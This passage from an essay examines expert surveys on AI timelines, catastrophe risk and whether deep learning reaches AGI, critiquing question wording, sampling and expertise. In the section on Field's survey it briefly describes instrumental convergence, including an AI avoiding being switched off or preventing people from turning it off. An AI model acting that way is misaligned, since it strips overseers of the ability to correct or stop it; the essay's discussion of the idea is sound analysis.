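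Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. A researcher who had seen a third of the distance covered in 10 years would, at the same pace, need another 20. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This gives some support to the earlier date, although each projection covers a single area and doesn't account for any acceleration.

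### Four questions about catastrophe

Each respondent also got one of three questions about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version was about future AI advances in general. A second covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. A third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version. In a separate question, respondents assumed HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

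| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI is "extremely bad" (five outcomes) | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

In both 2022 and 2023, the question about losing control of AI got a higher answer than the broader question about AI advances causing a catastrophe. It should have got a lower one, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce. One explanation from support theory is that naming a specific cause makes the event easier to imagine.

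The doubling of the median exaggerates this effect, since the mean estimate of the risk rose by a fifth. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. When the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, it passed half, so the median jumped from 5% to 10%.

Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points. Respondents may believe that most of the danger falls within those 100 years, or they may have paid little attention to the limit, and the data fit either explanation.

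The question with five outcomes produced the lowest mean: respondents gave an "extremely bad" future little more than half the probability they gave extinction in the general question. We might expect a higher figure, because "extremely bad" seems a broader idea than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume HLMI would exist. But they saw the four other outcomes and had to divide 100% among all five, which probably lowered their answers. Definitions may matter too, because a respondent could regard a world run by AI as disempowering without calling it extremely bad.

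Grace emphasises that the median was at least 5% in every version, and that anyone who sees a 5% risk within a century must see at least a 5% risk overall. This is a good argument for the modest claim that the typical respondent didn't dismiss the danger. It doesn't help a planner who needs to choose between 9% and 19% in order to multiply the probability by the size of the harm.

Some changes of wording make little difference. Among respondents who got a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, half saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models. Their answers were practically the same as the other half's.

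### The dispute over three scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey result in a way that didn't match the question it had asked. In 2025, the first survey of its expert panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked members to estimate what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented the average answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

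Four days after the release, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticised both the question and the institute's reporting of it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. One complaint was that the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, left out the words "best matching". It gave a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. But "rapid" can be the closest of the three descriptions even if AI never cures anything, so the chance that everything in the description comes true is presumably lower than 23%. The institute quickly accepted this point.

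A second complaint took longer to settle. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference. If *p* is a panelist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share expected to choose it otherwise, the expected share is

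*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

A panelist might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The institute scores answers by squared error, so 36% is the panelist's best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. The same beliefs can therefore lead to an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring.

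The formula also gives the probability of rapid progress implied by the reported 23%. If panelists expected 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it happened and 20% to see it when it had not, that probability was only about 4%. If they expected 70% and 0%, it was 33%. The share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when every panelist is always right.

Many panelists probably didn't answer the question as written, though all of the above assumes they did. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and ended without a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal reasonably concludes that nobody can be sure what the answers mean.

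The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel's votes because anyone can count them, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, leaving no agreed answer for scoring forecasts of the progress itself. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the others will say. Karger also objected that this one question had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence.

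These are fair points, and titotal agrees that the error doesn't discredit the rest of the report. But the need for a score doesn't justify leaving out the simpler question. As titotal suggests, the survey could ask panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then ask separately how the panel will vote. The direct answers would show what experts believe, and the institute could score the predictions about the vote.

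### Anchors and odds

Bouchard's main complaint was about the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this very fast progress and, in a comment on titotal's article, put the chance of it happening by 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. Someone who sees this scenario labelled "slow" beside two faster ones may take it as the least progress a reasonable person would expect.

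One of the report's authors replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The first point is logically correct, since a panelist who expects no progress can predict votes for "slow", but it doesn't resolve the worry about anchoring. The institute could test for anchoring by adding a "no significant progress" scenario for a random half of the panel and checking whether that half gives lower predictions for "rapid" than the other half.

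The software part of the scenario soon looked less ambitious. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by May 2026, an Anthropic model had completed software tasks of about three hours with 80% success in a test by the evaluation group METR. But Bouchard and the institute both read the description in 2025, and one took it to mean something close to AGI while the other took it to mean a plateau near current levels, so panelists could easily have differed as much.

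Background figures can act as anchors too. The institute asked panelists what share of US work hours would involve generative AI by 2030 and showed them a current figure of 2%. The median expert answered 18%, a ninefold increase. A later version of the source put the current figure at about 4.1%, which would make the same answer little more than a fourfold increase. Some panelists might have answered higher if they had seen 4.1%, but we can't say how many without a second group that was shown that figure.

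The most extreme format effect concerns rare events. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Bouchard notes that the median was 5% among those who answered in percentages. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

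This comparison changes both the examples and the format, and either could have a large effect. On a percentage scale, everything below 1% falls in a small range at one end that many people never use, while the "1 in X" format makes a millionth as easy to write as a tenth. The examples also give respondents very small numbers to anchor on.

Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% have a tiny number in mind. Someone with a true estimate of 0.0001% who felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents gave 10% or more. This is a convincing argument against rounding as the explanation, but a less convincing one against anchoring, in which people have no firm estimate and construct one from cues in the form.

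Grace also argues that researchers who have thought a lot about AI's social impact, and have probably come across other rare risks in the process, give similar or higher probabilities than the rest. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about the subject because they are worried. We also don't know that the lower answers are better, since a person who has just read about lightning may be too ready to write a large X. A random half of the next survey's respondents could answer in odds, some with examples and some without. This would at least show whether the format and examples change researchers' answers as much as the public's.

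### Wording a question about paths

All of these effects could change answers to questions about development paths, but few surveys of paths have tested for them. Several checks would make it easier to interpret answers to a question such as how likely current methods are to lead to AGI.

**Exclusive options.** A question that asks respondents to divide 100% among current methods, a new method and a hybrid has to define the boundaries between them. For instance, it could count a system as a hybrid only if removing the new component would leave it short of the definition of AGI. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked 75 specialists in AI safety and governance to divide the blame for an imagined AI catastrophe among several causes, and later conceded that the causes weren't clearly exclusive. One respondent had been unsure whether to include a nuclear war that a well-designed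 AI would have prevented.

In the same survey, the "none of these" answer, "other scenarios", got the highest median probability, 20%, compared with 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named causes. Without it, respondents would have had to divide its share among the five, making all of them look more likely. A survey about AGI needs two such answers, one for an unlisted route and one for AGI never arriving.

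The claim that a route "could lead to AGI" has no deadline, so nothing that happens can count against it. Wording such as "will have led to AGI by the end of 2040" fixes this by setting a date. It is usually clearer to ask first for the chance of AGI by that date and then for the chance of each route if AGI arrives.

Reports of a conditional forecast have to state the condition. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, rather than the 50% that the median year would suggest without the condition.

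Respondents should know who will decide whether the event has happened, and by what rule. One option is a majority vote of a named panel, as long as the form asks how likely a majority is, not what share of the panel would agree. The definition of the event also has to stay the same throughout. The institute's post about its 2026 survey defines AGI in the main text as beating a 90th-percentile professional, but in a footnote as beating the top human performance.

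Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern various AI scenarios deserve. They point out that a high rating could mean that a scenario is likely, disastrous or both, so a survey of AI development paths should ask about likelihood and impact in separate questions.

Survey designers can find many faults before a survey goes out by having a few people think aloud while answering it, as Grace and colleagues did, but some misunderstandings will remain. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later deadline than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The most important questions are therefore worth asking in two reasonable versions, assigned at random, with both results published.

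## Who answers these surveys, and what is their expertise worth?

Surveys of development paths usually go to people who build or study AI, but many of the questions are about governments, companies or the nature of intelligence. Respondents may know little about these subjects, and better wording can't fix that. Any question that asks for a probability also requires some skill at forecasting.

### Four kinds of expertise

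| Expertise | A question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Building AI systems | Will ten times more computing power make this kind of model much better at programming? |
| Understanding intelligence | Can a system that learns mainly from text come to reason about situations unlike any in its data? |
| Understanding institutions | If one company gets a year ahead of its rivals, will its government take control of it? |
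| Forecasting | How often do trends like this one last another ten years, and what probability follows from that? |

A single path can need all four. In Emergence, the most dangerous scenario in the survey by Kilian and colleagues, an arms race in Asia leads to a fast takeoff by current methods. An engineer who trains large models knows something about the methods, but how fast a machine could go from human level to far beyond it depends partly on what intelligence is, and whether countries would race depends on politics.

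Few people have all four kinds of expertise, since each takes years to acquire. Even within AI risk, experts know some areas better than others. Those in the MIT and Queensland Delphi study skipped the risks they didn't know well.

Survey authors could ask each group of experts only about its own subject. Suppose AI engineers see a 40% chance that one company gets far ahead by 2035, and political scientists see a 50% chance that its government would then take control. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Kilian and colleagues instead had the same respondents rate technical methods, company behaviour and international politics.

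The essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that deep learning researchers often predict AI will make a profession obsolete without knowing what its members do all day. These researchers have also often proved sceptics wrong, so they tend to dismiss outside criticism as uninformed. This is a good reason to ask nurses as well as programmers about the future of nursing. But the essay also described talk of imminent AGI as out of touch with reality, which looks overconfident given the rapid progress since then.

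### When experience leads to good judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of experts. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces reliable intuitions under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Chess meets both conditions, while picking stocks and predicting politics years ahead don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel just as confident when the conditions are missing.

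Researchers who predict whether next month's training run will work meet both conditions fairly well. Teams usually train many small models before a large one, and the models' errors tend to fall in a regular way as models and data grow. The result arrives within days or weeks, so researchers who were wrong can look for the reason. A very new design may break the pattern, but researchers soon find out if it does.

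Researchers predicting the path to AGI, by contrast, have no earlier cases to learn from, because the first AGI can arrive only once. Feedback is also slow. A researcher who predicted in 2023 that machines would do every task by 2047 may have to wait 24 years to find out whether the prediction was right.

Researchers get feedback on their predictions about intermediate steps, such as whether a larger model will solve problems that a smaller one couldn't. Someone who has made many such predictions has probably learned something about how far scaling can go. But nobody has had practice predicting the last step, from a better model to a machine that can do everything people can.

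The other three kinds of expertise have similar gaps. Political scientists have seen many arms races, but none over a technology that might improve itself. Psychologists can test theories of intelligence on people and animals, which may be poor guides to machines. Forecasters get plenty of feedback in tournaments, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so their skill may not carry over to events decades away.

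Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive judgement, but people can also reason from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead without waiting for feedback. If a researcher has an argument that current methods will reach AGI, others can check it without relying on the researcher's experience. However, most questionnaires collect a number without the argument behind it.

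### Finding respondents

No official list of AI experts exists, so each survey author has to choose a way of finding them.

Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had recently published at leading venues, a clear rule that others can repeat. But the rule favours people who build AI systems and misses those whose employers keep their work secret.

A survey can also draw on a broader range of conferences. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains that Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 conferences on subjects including machine learning, ethics, business and health care. It included mini-conferences for under-represented groups, and invited only experts living in the United States so that it could compare them with the American public. Nobody knows the make-up of the AI profession, so Pew could weight only the public's answers, and it describes the expert results as representing only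 the people who responded.

**Society members.** A membership list also lets the researcher calculate a response rate, as Müller and Bostrom did for the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Membership shows an interest in AI, but it may be a poor guide to a person's current work.

The organiser of an invited panel can choose a mix of economists, lawyers and engineers to suit the questions, and can set entry rules, as the Delphi study did. The risk is that organisers mostly invite people they know or whose work they admire.

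Kilian and colleagues used an open call, advertised partly on forums about AI alignment, whose readers tend to worry about AI already. Researchers can't calculate a response rate for an open call because they don't know how many people saw the invitation. Open calls are a poor way to find out what the typical AI researcher thinks, but they can still be useful for collecting ideas about possible paths, because one unusual respondent may contribute more than many typical ones.

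### People who don't reply

Even with a perfect list of experts to invite, a survey's results can be skewed if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 AI experts, of whom 300 are worried about a catastrophe and 700 aren't. If 30% of the worried experts reply, but only 10% of the others do, the survey gets 90 worried responses and 70 unworried ones. About 56% of respondents are then worried, compared with 30% of the experts invited.

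A larger sample wouldn't help here any more than it does with coarse likelihood ratings. Inviting 10,000 experts would still give 56%.

The response rate in this example is 16%, close to the 15% in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Without assumptions about the 840 people who didn't reply, the researcher can conclude only that between 9% and 93% of the experts are worried. This range is too wide in practice, because the experts who didn't reply are unlikely to all share one view. But it shows how much any conclusion depends on assumptions about them.

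A low response rate biases a survey only if people's views affect whether they reply. If 10% of each group had replied, the survey would have found the correct 30% on average. Grace and colleagues were therefore sensible to use a vague invitation and a $50 payment, which gave people with no interest in AI risk a reason to answer.

### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 responses from about 117 people, a rate of 38%. Respondents estimated how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what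 the people deploying them intended. The mean answers were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

The second mean is more than double the 16.2% that conference authors gave for extinction or disempowerment in the 2023 survey. The two surveys asked different questions, and they also sampled different groups. People who choose to work on AI risk usually do so because they already think the risk is high, so their answers partly reflect the beliefs that led them to the field.

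Differences between employers also affected the result. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave a mean answer of 80% to the second question, compared with about 28% for the 22 who named another organisation. The mean for all 27 was about 37%, so the MIRI respondents raised it by nine or ten points. MIRI staff were about 15% of the people invited and 19% of those who named an employer, so they don't seem to have replied much more readily than others. Most of their influence came from the mix of organisations invited.

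Bensinger also mentions that the surveyor may have influenced the answers. Bensinger had recently argued on a public forum that many safety researchers saw a high risk. Some respondents may have read the discussion and anchored on its figures, or wanted to please a surveyor whose views they knew. The survey can't show whether this happened, because everyone received it from the same person. A better test would be for a neutral organisation to send the same questions to a random half of the list.

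Even if respondents leaned towards Bensinger's view, the survey didn't confirm Bensinger's own prediction. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk much like the one in the first question above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so. Bensinger misjudged their views despite working in the field and knowing many of them.

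The other 2021 survey of specialists, with 75 respondents, found a mean probability of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse, so its figures should, if anything, have been higher than Bensinger's. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The answer format also differed, with a list of percentages that included fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Either the mix of respondents or the list could explain much of the gap.

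### Self-rated expertise and Field's survey

Some surveys have respondents rate their own expertise. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, those who claimed more knowledge gave less scattered ratings. But a self-rating measures how much people think they know compared with whoever they have in mind. A student may feel like an expert among friends, while a professor who works with leading researchers every day may choose "intermediate". People also discover gaps in their knowledge as they study a subject, so their self-rating can fall even as they learn more.

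Questions about particular ideas are more informative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied.

Everyone knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms. But 33% knew at most the name of the AI alignment problem, and 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which doesn't fit the 37% who knew at least a little about it.) The safety researchers, by contrast, were less familiar with harder machine-learning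 concepts.

Field also asked for agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers to four of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
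| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first statement is about a development path, and the groups' average ratings differ by more than a point. Surveying only academics would give an average of 2.40 (mild disagreement), while surveying equal numbers of academics and safety researchers would give about 3 (neutral).

All nine averages in the safety column are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work. The gap on whether the risks are overstated is too large to be chance, but so few people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent safety researchers in general.

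The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field takes this to mean that safety researchers should explain their ideas better, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that disagreement comes partly from differences in exposure to these ideas. Exposure may explain some of the disagreement, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same correlation. Familiarity with an idea also doesn't show that the idea is true.

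Familiarity matters when it affects whether someone has considered an objection. An engineer may believe people can always turn off a badly behaved AI without ever having heard the argument that the AI might prevent this. That engineer hasn't rejected the argument. An engineer who knows it well and still disagrees gives much better evidence about whether it is sound.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

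In a larger study, *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with American adults. They surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
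| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover people with jobs, and the last covers adults who use AI at work.

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about the future. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions quite well. Anyone who uses AI gets quick feedback on what it can do today, but neither group can yet check its predictions for 2030.

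Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experiences of AI's abilities rather than different theories of the labour market. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The staff certainly have unusual experience. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

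The questions about people's own work may not reveal much disagreement. Anthropic's staff and American workers have different jobs, and AI could well do far more of a programmer's work than a roofer's, so both groups could be right. The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a fairer test of disagreement because everyone is answering about the same event.

A Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, explains that the methods also differed. The adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. The staff answered an unweighted internal poll. Only the adults could choose "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollster repeated the survey with other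 adults in September, the figure was 44%. These differences are small compared with the 52-point gap.

### Jobs, money and funding

The staff's answers may reflect more than what they see at work. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and then work among others who agree. They may also profit if the company grows. Anthropic's management seems to take the financial motive seriously. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about people joining for the wrong reasons, and that job candidates were asked a blunt question about money.

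These pressures push in different directions. Employees of a company that relies on scaling have a reason to believe current methods will reach AGI. University researchers who can't afford the largest models have a reason to hope AGI will require a new method. Safety researchers need funders to take the danger seriously, while people who sell AI products may prefer customers not to think about it.

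It can even be hard to tell which answer serves a person's interests. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and xAI have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10–25% while continuing to build more powerful systems. Admitting that one's product might be disastrous seems bad for business, which makes the admission more believable. But it also makes the product sound powerful, and can support the argument that a careful company should build it before a careless one does.

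People with an incentive to give a certain answer can still be right, and those with the strongest incentives often have the best information. Excluding everyone who works at an AI company would remove most of the people who have seen the newest systems. Survey authors can ask respondents about their employer, funding and shares, and publish the results for each group. They could also question the same people before and after they change jobs. If researchers expected AGI soon even before they joined a company, they didn't get that view from the job. If their forecasts change after they join, the cause could be the pay, their colleagues or what they saw there. Comparing employees with and without shares would help separate the effect of pay from the other two.

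## What do researchers say about deep learning reaching general intelligence?

Two studies asked researchers directly whether deep learning can reach general intelligence. One collected ratings from hundreds of people, and the other recorded the reasons 25 people gave for their answers. The ratings got far more press coverage, but the reasons are easier to check against what has happened since.

### The AAAI survey

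The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society based in Washington. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, its president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who wrote a report on 17 research topics and surveyed the society's wider community about them. The survey received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of respondents were students, and 53% were in North America. As their main affiliation, 67% gave academia and 19% gave corporate research.

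When asked about the path to AGI, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This fits the mild disagreement that academics and industry researchers expressed in Field's smaller survey. Kilian's respondents, however, gave current methods an average rating of 0.50.

The 76% is probably a share of only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI that learns by acting through a physical body). Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the 76% is about 120 people.

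With 160 answers, sampling error would be about seven points in either direction, too little to explain such a large majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, since people who chose to answer the AGI questions may have had stronger views than those who skipped them. AAAI gives the same warning about its results on embodied AI.

The 76% is also the share of respondents who called scaling unlikely to reach AGI, not the probability that it will fail. If each of them gave scaling a 20% chance of reaching AGI and everyone else gave it 60%, the average would still be 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 60% ≈ 30%.

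### What counts as current, scaling and AGI?

Respondents could understand each important word in the phrase differently. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* uses "current methods" to mean known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". This definition is broad because researchers can combine known techniques in many ways nobody has tried. A respondent with a narrower definition might count only the systems on sale in early 2025.

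"Scaling" is just as unclear. It can mean training one model with more data and computing power, giving a finished model more time to work on each question, or running many copies together. *Position* (2026) argues that enlarging a single model brings diminishing returns, and that systems of cooperating AI agents are a more promising route to AGI. Someone who agrees could answer AAAI's question either way, depending on whether they count running a thousand cooperating copies of a current model as scaling.

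Researchers don't agree on what AGI means either. Four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that it has already arrived, according to Johnson, who wrote about their article for the university. Anyone who accepts their definition should say that current approaches have succeeded. A respondent who thinks AGI must also learn continuously and control a robot could say the same systems have a long way to go. The wording also sets no deadline, so the doubters may include some who think scaling would eventually produce AGI but that something else will produce it first.

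AAAI also asked the narrower question of whether neural networks alone are enough. Jones, in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, reports that the vast majority said no, and *Skepticism of the LLM Only Path*, a summary of *Nature*'s coverage, gives the figure as 84%. Most of those who said no wanted to add symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules and logic.

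When AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% of respondents said 50% or more, and 38.2% said 25% or less. These answers are hard to interpret because respondents could measure the percentage in different ways. If a neural network writes mathematical proofs and a logic program checks them, the checker might use 1% of the computing power but do half of the important work, so the system could be counted as 1% or 50% symbolic.

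### How the press narrowed the question

Several news reports replaced "current AI approaches" with something more specific. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that 76% doubted that scaling up large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would lead to human-level intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also referred to language models in its headline, although the article itself refers to existing AI systems in general. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models.

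AAAI's phrase covers all current approaches, including systems that learn by trial and error and specialised scientific programs. Anyone who doubts all of these together must also doubt language models on their own, so the press version is right about the direction of opinion. But it changes what would prove the doubters wrong. If a language model reached AGI after a lot of trial-and-error training, doubts about current approaches would have been wrong, while doubts about scaling language models alone could still have been correct.

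"Dead end" is also much stronger than "unlikely". Some of the reasons respondents gave Live Science are now out of date. They mentioned plateauing test scores and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared, but by November 2026 people were discussing what GPT-6 could do.

### Cremer's interviews

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the University of Oxford, interviewed 25 people in 2019 and early 2020 to find out why experts disagree. Cremer spoke to each person for 30 to 60 minutes and published the results in 2021. Eight worked in machine learning and seven elsewhere in computer science. The other ten were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. Cremer picked them for the variety of their arguments, so the study can't show how common any view is.

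Each interviewee considered what stops deep learning from producing high-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, Grace, and Cremer each defined this term differently. For Cremer, it meant an algorithmic system, or several working together, that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. No such tests existed, so interviewees had to decide for themselves which abilities mattered.

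The researchers Cremer interviewed named 40 limitations of deep learning, from poor grammar to a lack of conscious experience. Cremer kept the researchers' own terms, so some of the 40 may be the same problem under different names. Everyone agreed that deep learning was useful. The optimists thought the field might already have all the basic ideas and could reach human-level AI through trial and error, incremental improvements and much more computing power. The pessimists thought essential ideas were missing and that past successes might have been on the easier problems.

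One optimist made an argument against extreme confidence that applies to both sides. Suppose a reasonable account of AI implies a 50% chance of success within ten years. Someone who puts the overall chance at 0.1% can give that account at most a 0.2% chance of being right, because 0.2% × 50% is already 0.1%. Few people have strong enough evidence to be that sure a serious rival view is wrong.

### Five sources of disagreement

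Cremer looked for issues that both sides used to support opposite conclusions, and found five. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) later used the same five to examine whether deep learning is enough.

**Abstraction** means keeping what matters about something and ignoring the rest, as when a child recognises a chair of any colour from any angle. Optimists credited neural networks' success to their ability to find useful representations without help from human experts. Pessimists replied that networks were still poor at higher-order concepts and at separating a scene into parts they could recombine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the AAAI report, made a similar argument to Live Science in 2025. He thinks the circuits inside current models have to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, which leaves gaps.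 These gaps would explain why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman programs at the board game Go.

The second issue was generalisation, or how well a network handles cases it hasn't seen. Optimists were impressed by networks' results on test data, while pessimists thought networks needed far too much extra data for each new feature. Both could be right, because test data usually resembles the training data. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) uses the term "brittleness" for networks' unpredictable errors in situations that differ from those in training.

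Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning can build explanatory models of the world, and whether it needs to. A system can learn from records that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but it needs a causal model to predict that handing out umbrellas won't make the streets wet. Pessimists saw the lack of such skills as a sign that new ideas are needed. Optimists generally replied that deep learning would acquire a missing skill or that intelligence didn't require it. The second claim is hard to refute without an agreed definition of intelligence.

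Researchers disagreed about whether networks would learn to plan, breaking a distant goal into smaller steps, simply by training in complex enough environments. Optimists thought reasoning, planning and other new skills might emerge as systems grew, while pessimists rarely believed that more data and computing power would be enough.

Finally, a system may have to learn by **intervening** in the world instead of just observing it. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that a system that only reads text or watches video typically learns correlations, while one that acts can test its ideas about causes. But it adds that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning causal models. Robots can also practise in simulations, and only 20% of those who answered AAAI's questions on embodied AI thought that research on it had to use real robots.

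### Gwern's criticism

Soon after Cremer's study came out, the writer Gwern pointed out in an online discussion that it was already dated, because the interviews took place before GPT-3, the 2020 language model that convinced many people of the power of scaling, and before several advances in images and planning. Gwern found some of the quotations obsolete and predicted that the pessimists would repeat the same views more loudly if interviewed again, which Gwern regarded as pessimism presented as seriousness.

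Cremer replied that the study was meant to help readers engage with the view they didn't hold. Cremer said a year of progress couldn't settle the disagreement, because no position had rested on just a few papers and both sides relied partly on worldviews that nobody could yet test. Cremer added that the interviewees weren't loud or angry, and that their opposing views didn't make them unserious.

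Gwern was right about the dates, and Cremer was right that a year of results couldn't settle a disagreement about the nature of intelligence. But Cremer's point about untestable worldviews is a reason to give the experts' conclusions less weight. If no result could have changed an expert's mind, we can learn little from that expert's opinion about which results to expect. The limitations the experts named are more useful, because we can check many of them.

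### The limitations in late 2026

*Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 paper by Cremer and Whittlestone based on the same interviews, defines 34 limitations in one line each. The table compares ten of them with AI systems in late 2026. The ten are mostly those with good recent evidence, so the table's proportions may not hold for all 34.

| Limitation | Late 2026 | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
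| Grammar | Overcome | Scaling |
| Mathematical reasoning | Overcome | New training methods, with scaling |
| Analogical reasoning | Overcome | Scaling and new training methods |
| Theorising and hypothesising | Partly overcome | New training methods |
| Flexible memory | Partly overcome | Added tools |
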